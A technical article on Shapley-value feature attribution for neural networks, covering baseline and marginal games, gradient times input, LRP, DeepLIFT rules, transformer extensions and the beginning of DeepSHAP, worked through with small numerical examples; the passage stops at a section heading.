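# DeepSHAP and gradient-based approximations of Shapley values in neural networks

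## What quantity are these methods trying to approximate?

Feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among its input features. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of dying within fifteen years at 30 percent. An attribution method returns one number each for age, blood pressure, weight and so on, positive if the feature raised the estimate and negative if it lowered it. A popular way to choose those numbers is the Shapley value, a rule for sharing the proceeds of joint work that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Calculating Shapley values exactly is usually impractical for a neural network because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features. DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and expected gradients instead use one or more backward passes through the network.

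A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. A ReLU unit, a very common kind, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the network's output changes as that feature changes slightly. A backward pass computes the whole gradient in one sweep from the output back to the inputs, regardless of the number of features, and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations of the network.

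### The Shapley value

Shapley's setting is a game that players can join in any combination. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day, and ask how to pay each of them. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ for the payoff when only the coalition $S$ takes part. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

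$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds by joining $S$. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the members of $S$, and nobody else, arrive before $i$. So the Shapley value of $i$ is the average amount it adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

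Two players can be ordered in only two ways, so the sum fits in a small table. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) use the model $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+x_2)^3$ with $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$, and set absent features to zero.

| Order of arrival | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $5^3-0^3=125$ | $6^3-5^3=91$ | 216 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | $6^3-1^3=215$ | $1^3-0^3=1$ | 216 |
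| Average (Shapley value) | 170 | 46 | 216 |

The two features interact, so each is worth more to a coalition that already contains the other. Averaging over orders is how the Shapley value shares out that joint part. (Their second example, the smaller of the two features at the same input, contains a slip. They print 2.5 and −1.5, but the minimum stays at zero until both features have arrived, so whichever comes last adds the whole 1 and each feature should get 0.5.)

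In every row the contributions add up to 216, the full change in output. This property, called completeness, means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the prediction with every feature absent. It is also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta. The Shapley value also gives zero to a player who never changes the payoff, gives equal shares to interchangeable players, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games. It is the only rule with all four properties, which is much of its appeal. But these properties are guaranteed for the game $v$, and they apply to a model only as far as $v$ reflects that model.

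### Turning a network into a game

Shapley values are defined for games in which players can be absent, but a network needs a number for every input, and no number means "absent". The analyst therefore has to choose what values stand in for absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes this as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

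Call the example whose prediction is to be divided the explained input, $x$. The simplest choice is to pick one reference input, the baseline $b$, and fill each absent slot with the baseline's value:

$$v_b(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}),$$

where $x_S$ holds the explained input's values for the features in $S$ and $b_{\bar S}$ holds the baseline's values for the rest. The Shapley values of this game are baseline Shapley values. The cube example used the baseline $(0,0)$.

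One baseline can be hard to defend, though. A black image is a natural baseline for photographs until the object of interest is itself black: a pixel that matches the baseline can get no credit. A common remedy is a background set $B$, a sample of many baselines, usually from the training data. The payoff is then an average over the set:

$$v_B(S)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}).$$

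This game gives marginal Shapley values, also called interventional Shapley values. The values filled in for absent features don't depend on the features already present, so a man's height of two metres can be combined with the weight of a small child.

Conditional Shapley values avoid such hybrids by drawing the absent features from their distribution given the present ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

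Conditional and marginal values coincide when the features are statistically independent, but they can differ greatly when the features are dependent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the attributions to the two features must sum to ½.

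| Features present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$** | **½, 0** | **¼, ¼** |

The two games differ only in the third row. Once $x_2=1$ is known, $x_1$ must also be 1, so the conditional payoff rises to 1 even though the model does not use $x_2$. Whichever feature is added first therefore receives the full ½, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ¼. In the marginal game, adding $x_2$ changes nothing in either order, so $x_1$ receives the full ½.

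Researchers have disagreed since the method first became popular about whether the right quantity is the conditional or the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, then approximated it by the marginal one, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal expectation was the right quantity, because feeding a value into a program is an intervention on its input, and changing one input leaves the others unchanged.

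Fairness can be used to argue for either conditional or marginal values. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) describe a hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, and ignores whether the applicant is good at lifting. In their data, every good lifter is male. For a man who lifts well, the conditional values are 0.05 for sex and 0.05 for lifting, while the marginal values are 0.10 and 0. An auditor with only the conditional values would conclude that the model weighs lifting ability as heavily as sex. But Chen and colleagues point out that spreading credit across correlated features can expose a model that relies on a protected characteristic through a proxy. An auditor might reasonably want both the marginal values, which show what the function uses, and the conditional values, which show what information about the person predicts the output.

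Conditional values are also much harder to estimate. Very few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, to use an example from Chen and colleagues, so there are soon almost no matching records to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the extreme case, in which no other record shares any value with the explained input. The first feature added then identifies the record uniquely and receives all the credit, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does.

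The way these methods work mostly determines which quantity they approximate. A backward pass works on the network's weights and inputs, and nothing in it represents how features depend on each other in the data. Baseline and marginal Shapley values are therefore the natural targets.

### Marginal values are averages of baseline values

The two targets are closely related. Write $c(S)$ for the factorial weight in Shapley's formula, which depends only on the size of the coalition. Then

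$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_i(v_B)&=\sum_{S} c(S)\,\bigl[v_B(S\cup\{i\})-v_B(S)\bigr]\\
&=\sum_{S} c(S)\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\bigl[v_b(S\cup\{i\})-v_b(S)\bigr]\\
&=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\phi_i(v_b).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line substitutes the definition of $v_B$, and the third swaps the order of the two sums. So the marginal Shapley value is the plain average of the baseline Shapley values over the background set. In the copy example, $x_1$ gets 1 against the baseline $(0,0)$ and 0 against $(1,1)$, which average to its marginal value of ½. The swap fails for conditional values because the records being averaged change with $S$.

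Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proved this result to justify DeepSHAP, which handles one baseline at a time and averages at the end. They also showed how much the explanation depends on the background set. When they compared a 67-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex drove his high predicted mortality. When they used the same model to compare him with other men over 60, neither mattered any more. The first comparison explains why his risk is higher than most people's, and the second explains why it is higher than that of men like him.

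Merrick and Taly reached the same decomposition independently. Because each baseline yields its own attribution, they also use the spread of those attributions to compute a confidence interval for the average.

### Linear models have a formula

For one class of model, none of this needs any enumeration. Let $f(x)=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$. Switching feature $i$ from its baseline value to its value in the explained input changes the output by $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, no matter which other features are present. Every order of arrival gives the same contribution, so that contribution is the baseline Shapley value. Averaging over the background set gives the marginal value:

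$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean in the background set. In words, it is the weight times the difference from the mean. Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP and credit earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Their statement gives the leftover constant as the model's intercept, which is correct only if the weighted feature means sum to zero; in general it is the average prediction.

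The formula also shows that a poorly chosen baseline can make attributions depend on how a feature is coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues take a linear model with sex as one of its features and use an all-zeros baseline. When male is coded as 0, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0. Recoding male as 1, and adjusting the model so that its predictions stay the same, changes the attribution to −10. With the mean as the baseline, the attribution is the same under either coding.

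The average input can replace the whole background set here, but not in general. The substitution fails even for a single ReLU unit. Suppose the explained input is 1 and the background set consists of −1 and 1. The average baseline, 0, gives an attribution of 1. The baselines −1 and 1 give attributions of 1 and 0, so the marginal value is their average, ½.

### Why exact values cost so much

For a general network, Shapley's formula requires the payoffs of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, computed the full sum on 100 inputs for a small network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. Each input took $2^{18}=262{,}144$ network evaluations. They put the practical limit at about 20 to 25 features. Thirty features would need over a billion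 evaluations per input, and using a background set of 100 baselines multiplies any of these evaluation counts by 100. A small image of 784 pixels has about $10^{236}$ coalitions.

A fast algorithm for computing exact Shapley values in all neural networks is unlikely to exist. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that computing even baseline Shapley values is intractable for networks of sigmoid units, which replace the ReLU's kink with a smooth S-shaped curve. Their proof uses a weighted voting problem, which is to determine whether a particular voter can ever change the result, given each voter's number of votes and the quota to reach. This problem is co-NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for problems in that class. They construct a network that imitates the vote, in which a feature's Shapley value exceeds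 a set threshold exactly when the corresponding voter can change the result. A fast exact method for all sigmoid networks would therefore solve the voting problem too. The result applies to the worst case, so fast exact methods might still exist for networks with a suitably restricted design, as they do for decision trees and linear models.

For ordinary networks, the remaining option is sampling. This method draws a random order of the features, switches them one by one from baseline to explained input, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over many orders. The resulting sampled Shapley values are unbiased, meaning they have no systematic error, only noise that shrinks as the number of orders grows. They can therefore serve as a reference for testing faster methods when enumeration is impossible. Ancona and colleagues used them this way on 50 images of handwritten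 digits, which took about four hours and 6 million evaluations. Sampling estimators are still improving. Many now use paired sampling, which evaluates each coalition together with its complement. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that pairing helps because the Shapley value depends only on the part of the game that changes sign when a coalition and its complement are swapped, and pairing removes the rest. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only that part and reaches state-of-the-art accuracy at larger sampling budgets. Any finite sample still leaves some noise, and a comparison against sampled values means little unless that noise is well below the error under study.

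## How do gradient-times-input, LRP and DeepLIFT pass credit backwards through a network?

Sampling uses only the network's outputs, but requires thousands of them. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT instead use the network's internal weights and activations. Each method starts with a quantity at the output, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this until all of it has reached the input features. The methods handle weighted sums in mostly the same way, using the weights to determine each unit's share. They differ in how they handle nonlinear functions, which account for most of the deviation from the exact Shapley values.

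The same notation works for all of them. Unit $j$ takes the activations $a_i$ of the layer below (in the first layer, the features themselves) and computes

$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ij}a_i+\theta_j,\qquad a_j=g(z_j).$$

The $w_{ij}$ are weights, $g$ is a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, and the constant $\theta_j$ is the unit's bias term, which is unrelated to the statistical bias of an estimator.

### Gradient times input

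The simplest method multiplies each feature by its gradient:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) explains why multiplying the gradient by the input matters, using a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C=1.05x_1+10x_2$. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 dollars into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives each investment's contribution to the total, whereas the gradient alone gives the effect of adding a dollar.

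*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order Taylor approximation. It estimates how far the output would fall if the feature went to zero and the gradient stayed constant at its value for the explained input. The estimate is exact for a linear model. The method always uses zero as its baseline, whether or not zero means anything for the data.

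It can fail completely when a unit is saturated, meaning that its output has stopped responding to its input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a network of one ReLU unit:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2),\qquad f=1-h.$$

The output is 0 when both features are 0. Raising either feature to 1 raises the output to 1, and raising the other as well changes nothing. At $(1,1)$ the ReLU's input is −1, so its slope is zero and gradient times input gives $(0,0)$ even though the output is 1. Removing one feature at a time also gives each feature zero credit, because the other feature alone keeps the output at 1. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the first feature added raises the output by 1 and each feature comes first in half of the orderings.

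Gradient times input can also change abruptly at a threshold. For a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, the feature's score is 0 just below $x=10$ and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output has barely risen above zero. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this effect in a test on simulated DNA, where scores for a short sequence pattern jumped once the pattern matched its template well enough, then differed little between good matches and better ones.

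### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP began from a different idea. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide an image classifier's score among pixels, and they started from a conservation requirement. Every unit gets a relevance $R$, and the total is the same in every layer:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

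Conservation alone settles very little. Bach and colleagues give a rule that satisfies it while handing every feature a share with the same sign as the prediction, so that no pixel could ever count as evidence against. LRP is therefore a family of rules. The basic one passes each unit's relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed to the weighted sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

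The nonlinearity does not appear at all. Whatever relevance $a_j$ has, $z_j$ takes over unchanged.

Two things disturb the bookkeeping. The shares add up to $1-\theta_j/z_j$ rather than 1, because the bias term absorbs its own part (or injects some, if it has the opposite sign to $z_j$). And when $z_j$ is close to zero the shares can become enormous. The epsilon rule controls the second problem with a small positive constant:

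$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,$$

where $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ counts as +1. The constant absorbs relevance too, and if it is very large, almost nothing reaches the inputs. Another variant in the same paper, the alpha-beta rule, separates the positive contributions to $z_j$ from the negative ones, normalises each group by its own total, and mixes them in proportions that the analyst picks.

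Bach and colleagues presented LRP as something other than a derivative method, since the rule never differentiates anything. For the most common kind of network the distinction disappears. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that LRP then reduces to gradient times input, and the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that in some layer $R_j=a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is $f(x)$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. With $\varepsilon$ negligible, the layer below gets

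$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}
=a_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

For a ReLU, $g(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the same as its slope. The sum is then the chain rule, so $R_i=a_i\,\partial f/\partial a_i$, and the same step applies at each layer down to the input.

The equality requires ReLU nonlinearities, a vanishing $\varepsilon$, and a denominator that includes the bias term. A network without bias terms meets the last condition automatically, but a network with them can meet it too. Bias terms matter mainly for completeness. In a ReLU network without them, doubling the input doubles the output, so the products $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ sum to exactly $f(x)$. With bias terms, the sum can be far from $f(x)$. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ outputs 2 at $x=12$, but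 gradient times input assigns 12 to the feature. In the saturated network above, the bias term of the output unit absorbs all the relevance, so LRP gives $(0,0)$, as gradient times input does.

### DeepLIFT: differences instead of slopes

DeepLIFT, introduced in the two papers by Shrikumar and colleagues, makes the baseline explicit. The user picks a baseline $b$, runs the network once on $b$ and once on the explained input, and records every unit's activation both times. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two runs. For a target unit $t$ and a set of units $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that together determine it, DeepLIFT assigns contributions $C$ with

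$$\sum_{i} C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t,$$

which is completeness, applied at every unit and not just at the output. A difference can be large where the slope is zero, so credit still gets through a saturated unit.

The quantity that travels backwards is the multiplier, the contribution per unit of difference:

$$m_{\Delta x\Delta t}=\frac{C_{\Delta x\Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

It resembles a partial derivative, but over a finite change rather than an infinitesimal one, and it obeys the same chain rule. If the features $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed the target,

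$$m_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\sum_j m_{\Delta x_i\Delta y_j}\,m_{\Delta y_j\Delta t}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over $i$ shows that this preserves completeness. On the right, $\sum_i m_{\Delta x_i\Delta y_j}\Delta x_i$ equals $\Delta y_j$, and $\sum_j m_{\Delta y_j\Delta t}\Delta y_j$ equals $\Delta t$. So each kind of layer only needs a rule that accounts for that layer's own differences.

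For a weighted sum, $\Delta z_j=\sum_i w_{ij}\Delta a_i$, so the linear rule uses the weight as the multiplier. The bias term cancels in the subtraction, so DeepLIFT does not lose credit to bias terms the way LRP does, as Koenen and Wright (2023) note in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*.

A nonlinearity has a single input, so all of its change in output must belong to that input. This gives the Rescale rule:

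$$m_{\Delta z\Delta y}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}=\frac{g(z)-g(z^0)}{z-z^0},$$

where $z^0$ is the value in the baseline run. When the two values nearly coincide, the ordinary derivative stands in for the ratio.

In the saturated network with baseline $(0,0)$, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each feature has an overall multiplier of $(-1)\times\tfrac12\times(-1)=\tfrac12$ and a contribution of ½, which is its exact Shapley value. The threshold problem also goes away, since the feature in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ at $x=12$ now gets a contribution of 2.

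The credit each feature gets also depends on which output we explain. Suppose a classifier ends in a sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability, and the score is $x_1+x_2$ with both baselines at 0. With $x_1=100$ and $x_2=0$, the probability rises from 0.5 to nearly 1 and $x_1$ gets 0.5. With both features at 100, each gets only 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this attenuation misleading and recommend explaining the score before the sigmoid, where $x_1$ gets 100 in both cases. But the score and the probability define different Shapley games, and 0.25 is the correct Shapley value for the probability because either feature alone would have been enough to bring it close to 1.

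The user chooses the baseline too. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues also tried averaging over several baselines made by shuffling the original sequence. DeepSHAP later used this kind of averaging to estimate marginal Shapley values.

### The same backward pass with different slopes

An ordinary gradient is a sum over all paths from a feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes $g'(z)$ at the nonlinearities it crosses. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT with Rescale compute the same sum with another number in place of $g'(z)$.

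| Method | Feature factor | Slope at each nonlinearity | On the graph of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $x_i$ | $g'(z)$ | tangent at $z$ |
| LRP, $\varepsilon\to0$ | $x_i$ | $g(z)/z$ | line from the origin to the point at $z$ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $x_i-b_i$ | $\dfrac{g(z)-g(z^0)}{z-z^0}$ | chord from the baseline point to the point at $z$ |

Most of the known equivalences follow from the last column. On a ReLU, the tangent and the line from the origin have the same slope everywhere except at the kink. DeepLIFT agrees with LRP if the network has no bias terms, the baseline is zero and $g(0)=0$, because every unit is then zero in the baseline run and all the chords start from the origin. A ReLU network that meets these conditions therefore gets the same attributions from all three methods. Koenen and Wright leave out the condition on bias terms when they summarise this result,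 but it is needed because the saturated network is a ReLU network with a zero baseline, and its bias terms are enough to make the attributions differ between $(0,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

The table also explains why LRP fails for some nonlinearities. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so at $z=0.01$ the ratio $g(z)/z$ is about 50, while the real slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with four nonlinearities, then removed random sets of pixels and checked how well the summed attributions predicted the change in output. LRP failed this test for the sigmoid and for the softplus, a smoothed ReLU that is also nonzero at zero, and its attributions were concentrated on a few pixels.

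Deep-learning libraries already compute gradients, so an analyst can implement either method by overriding the gradient of each nonlinearity. Ancona and colleagues published a version for LRP that takes five lines of code.

### Linearised Shapley values

Replacing every nonlinearity in a network with a straight line makes the whole network linear. Each feature's baseline Shapley value in that linear network is its change from baseline times its overall weight. The methods in the table all work this way. Gradient times input uses the tangent at each unit, and LRP uses a line from the origin. Each gives the exact Shapley values of its linearized network against a zero baseline. Rescale uses the chord between the unit's values in the baseline run and the actual run. Only the chord is guaranteed to match the real unit in both runs, so only Rescale guarantees completeness regardless of the bias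 terms.

Chen and colleagues, in the 2019 paper that justified DeepSHAP's averaging, reach the same reading of Rescale one unit at a time. Take $y=g(z)$ with $z=\sum_i w_ix_i+\theta$. As a function of $z$ alone, $g$ is a game with one player, whose Shapley value is the full change $\Delta y$. Rescale then divides that change among the features as a linear function would:

$$\phi_i\approx \Delta y\,\frac{w_i\,\Delta x_i}{\Delta z}.$$

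Each stage is exact for its own function, but the combination is only an approximation. This is because a feature's marginal contribution depends on the value of $z$ given the features already present, while Rescale uses the same slope for all coalitions.

The approximation is worst when positive and negative contributions cancel. The two runs may then put $z$ in nearly the same place, while a coalition with only the positive features would push it far outside the stretch that the chord covers. Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for this. It collects the positive terms $w_i\Delta x_i$ into $\Delta z^+$ and the negative ones into $\Delta z^-$, and treats the two groups as players:

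$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta y^+&=\tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0+\Delta z^+)-g(z^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0+\Delta z^-+\Delta z^+)-g(z^0+\Delta z^-)\bigr],\\
\Delta y^-&=\tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0+\Delta z^-)-g(z^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0+\Delta z^++\Delta z^-)-g(z^0+\Delta z^+)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

These are the two-player Shapley values, which average each group's contribution over the two orders in which the groups can be added. Each group has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ or $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$, and the rule still divides credit linearly within a group. It adds little computation, since it evaluates $g$ at four points and never reruns the network. In deeper layers, DeepLIFT tracks the positive and negative parts of every unit's difference separately.

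RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values for a single unit with one positive and one negative contribution. When several features push the same way, it splits their combined credit in proportion to their contributions. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(2,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel and Rescale both give $(\tfrac43,\tfrac23)$, whereas the exact values are $(\tfrac32,\tfrac12)$. Chen and colleagues also tried splitting the contributions at their mean instead of at zero.

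### The smaller of two inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues use a tiny network to separate the two rules. It computes the smaller of two features with one ReLU:

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Let the explained input be $(2,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. As in the earlier example of a minimum, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and each feature's exact Shapley value is ½.

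At $(2,1)$ the ReLU's input is 1, so its slope is 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is $1-1=0$ and the gradient for $x_2$ is 1, so gradient times input gives $(0,1)$.

LRP reaches the same result in more steps. The output unit has relevance 1. Its inputs are $x_1$, which contributes 2, and the ReLU, which contributes −1, so it passes relevance 2 directly to $x_1$ and −1 to the ReLU. The ReLU's inputs sum to $2-1=1$, so it passes $\tfrac21\times(-1)=-2$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{-1}{1}\times(-1)=1$ to $x_2$. The total for $x_1$ is $2-2=0$.

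Under Rescale, the ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the attributions are again $(0,1)$. Replacing the ReLU with the chord turns the network into $x_1-(x_1-x_2)=x_2$, where $x_1$ is irrelevant. But the coalition with only $x_2$ feeds −1 into the ReLU, which is outside the chord's range. The real network outputs 0 there, and the linear one outputs 1.

RevealCancel does consider −1. Its positive part is 2 and its negative part is −1, so

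$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac32,\qquad
\Delta y^-=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-2)=-\tfrac12.$$

The output subtracts the ReLU. Feature $x_1$ therefore gets $2-\tfrac32=\tfrac12$, and $x_2$ gets $0-(-\tfrac12)=\tfrac12$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| LRP | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | ½ | ½ |
| Exact Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

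Gradient times input depends only on the input being explained and the function's gradient at that input. LRP and DeepLIFT apply their rules unit by unit, so they can produce different attributions for two networks that compute the same function but are wired differently.

The same kind of error occurred in trained networks. In a DNA simulation, Shrikumar and colleagues planted binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, in random sequences of 200 letters. They trained a network to recognise, among other things, when both patterns were present, which, like the minimum, depends on the two inputs together. Gradient times input and Rescale occasionally gave TAL1 no credit in sequences that contained both patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. RevealCancel also did best in a test on handwritten digits, which involved erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the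 image, to make the network mistake one digit for another. Both experiments support RevealCancel as a way to find important features, but they are weaker evidence that it approximates Shapley values accurately, because neither compared its attributions with those values.

Shrikumar and colleagues preferred Rescale in the DNA network's convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for patterns. They argue that if a unit's input stays below its threshold in both runs, its fluctuations are probably noise, and Rescale assigns them no credit. This may help when looking for DNA patterns, but the resulting attributions can differ from the Shapley values. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$ at $(3,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the unit outputs 0 in both runs, so Rescale returns $(0,0)$. RevealCancel returns the exact Shapley values, $(1,-1)$, which are nonzero because changing $x_1$ alone would have raised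 the output to 2.

### Products, attention and transformers

The nonlinearities so far have each had one input, but many networks also multiply activations together, and the modified-gradient recipe can lose completeness at these products. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(2,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. Rescale multipliers for the ReLUs, combined with the ordinary gradient for the product, give each feature 1, so the attributions total 2 instead of 1. Ancona and colleagues also found that this form of DeepLIFT did not give meaningful results for LSTMs, recurrent networks whose gates work by multiplication.

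The 2016 DeepLIFT preprint already contained a remedy. For $y=uv$ it suggests the multipliers

$$m_{\Delta u\Delta y}=v^0+\tfrac12\Delta v,\qquad m_{\Delta v\Delta y}=u^0+\tfrac12\Delta u.$$

The resulting contributions are the exact Shapley values of a two-player game in which the factors are the players and can join in either order. In the example, they reduce the attributions to the correct value of ½ each. The preprint's rule for a maximum is cruder, because it gives all the credit to the largest input. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, it gives $(2,0)$, whereas the exact Shapley values are $(\tfrac32,\tfrac12)$.

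Attribution methods had to handle products once the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, came into use. Its attention layers multiply "query" and "key" vectors and normalise the results with a softmax function, which gives a weight for each pair of input positions. They then multiply those weights by "value" vectors. Researchers have mostly extended LRP, rather than DeepLIFT, to handle these products. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proves that the plain relevance rule gives each factor of a matrix product the full incoming relevance, so the total doubles, and corrects this by normalising the two shares.

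The other obstacle is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that gradient times input never conserves relevance there and describes a "relevance collapse". This happens because increasing all the activations by ten percent also increases their standard deviation by ten percent, so the output hardly changes. Gradient times input measures the effect of this proportional change, so its sum across the layer is near zero.

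Two families of rules have come out of this work. One treats the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics as constants, fixed at their values in the forward pass, and sends relevance only through the value vectors. The other is AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024. It also propagates relevance through the softmax and the query–key product, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), AttnLRP gives half the relevance of a product to the attention weights and half to the values, and linearises the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion. With a zero baseline, the equal split is the Shapley value of a two-factor product, and the 2016 DeepLIFT rule gives the same result. LRP distributes $f(x)$ itself rather than its difference from a chosen baseline, so its totals do not generally match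 those of a baseline Shapley value.

The choice between the families may matter little in some applications. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied LRP to a model that predicts how cells respond to perturbations. Replacing AttnLRP with the rule that holds attention fixed barely changed the ranking of genes, with correlations of 0.999 when relevance came from the same cells and 0.946 when it came from all cells. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, got no interpretable maps from AttnLRP for two of them and used gradient times input instead. One of the two uses a frozen component to convert its input into discrete codes, which the study identifies as a barrier to relevance.

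Implementations still follow the pattern that Ancona and colleagues described. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces failures of language models, computes relevance as a modified gradient times input in a single backward pass, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does the same for forecasting models. But with this approach, each new type of layer needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) therefore defines rules for elementary tensor operations such as addition and multiplication, so any architecture built from operations already covered needs no new rules.

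## How does DeepSHAP turn DeepLIFT into an estimate of Shapley values?

DeepLIFT leaves open the rule for each kind of layer and the choice of baseline. DeepSHAP derives the rules from the Shapley value by calculating exactly how each small piece of a network should share credit among its inputs. It also replaces the single baseline with a background set and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee proposed the exact solutions for small pieces in 2017. The averaging came in 2019 as a correction. Without it, the method can give badly wrong results on very simple networks.

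### The 2017 proposal

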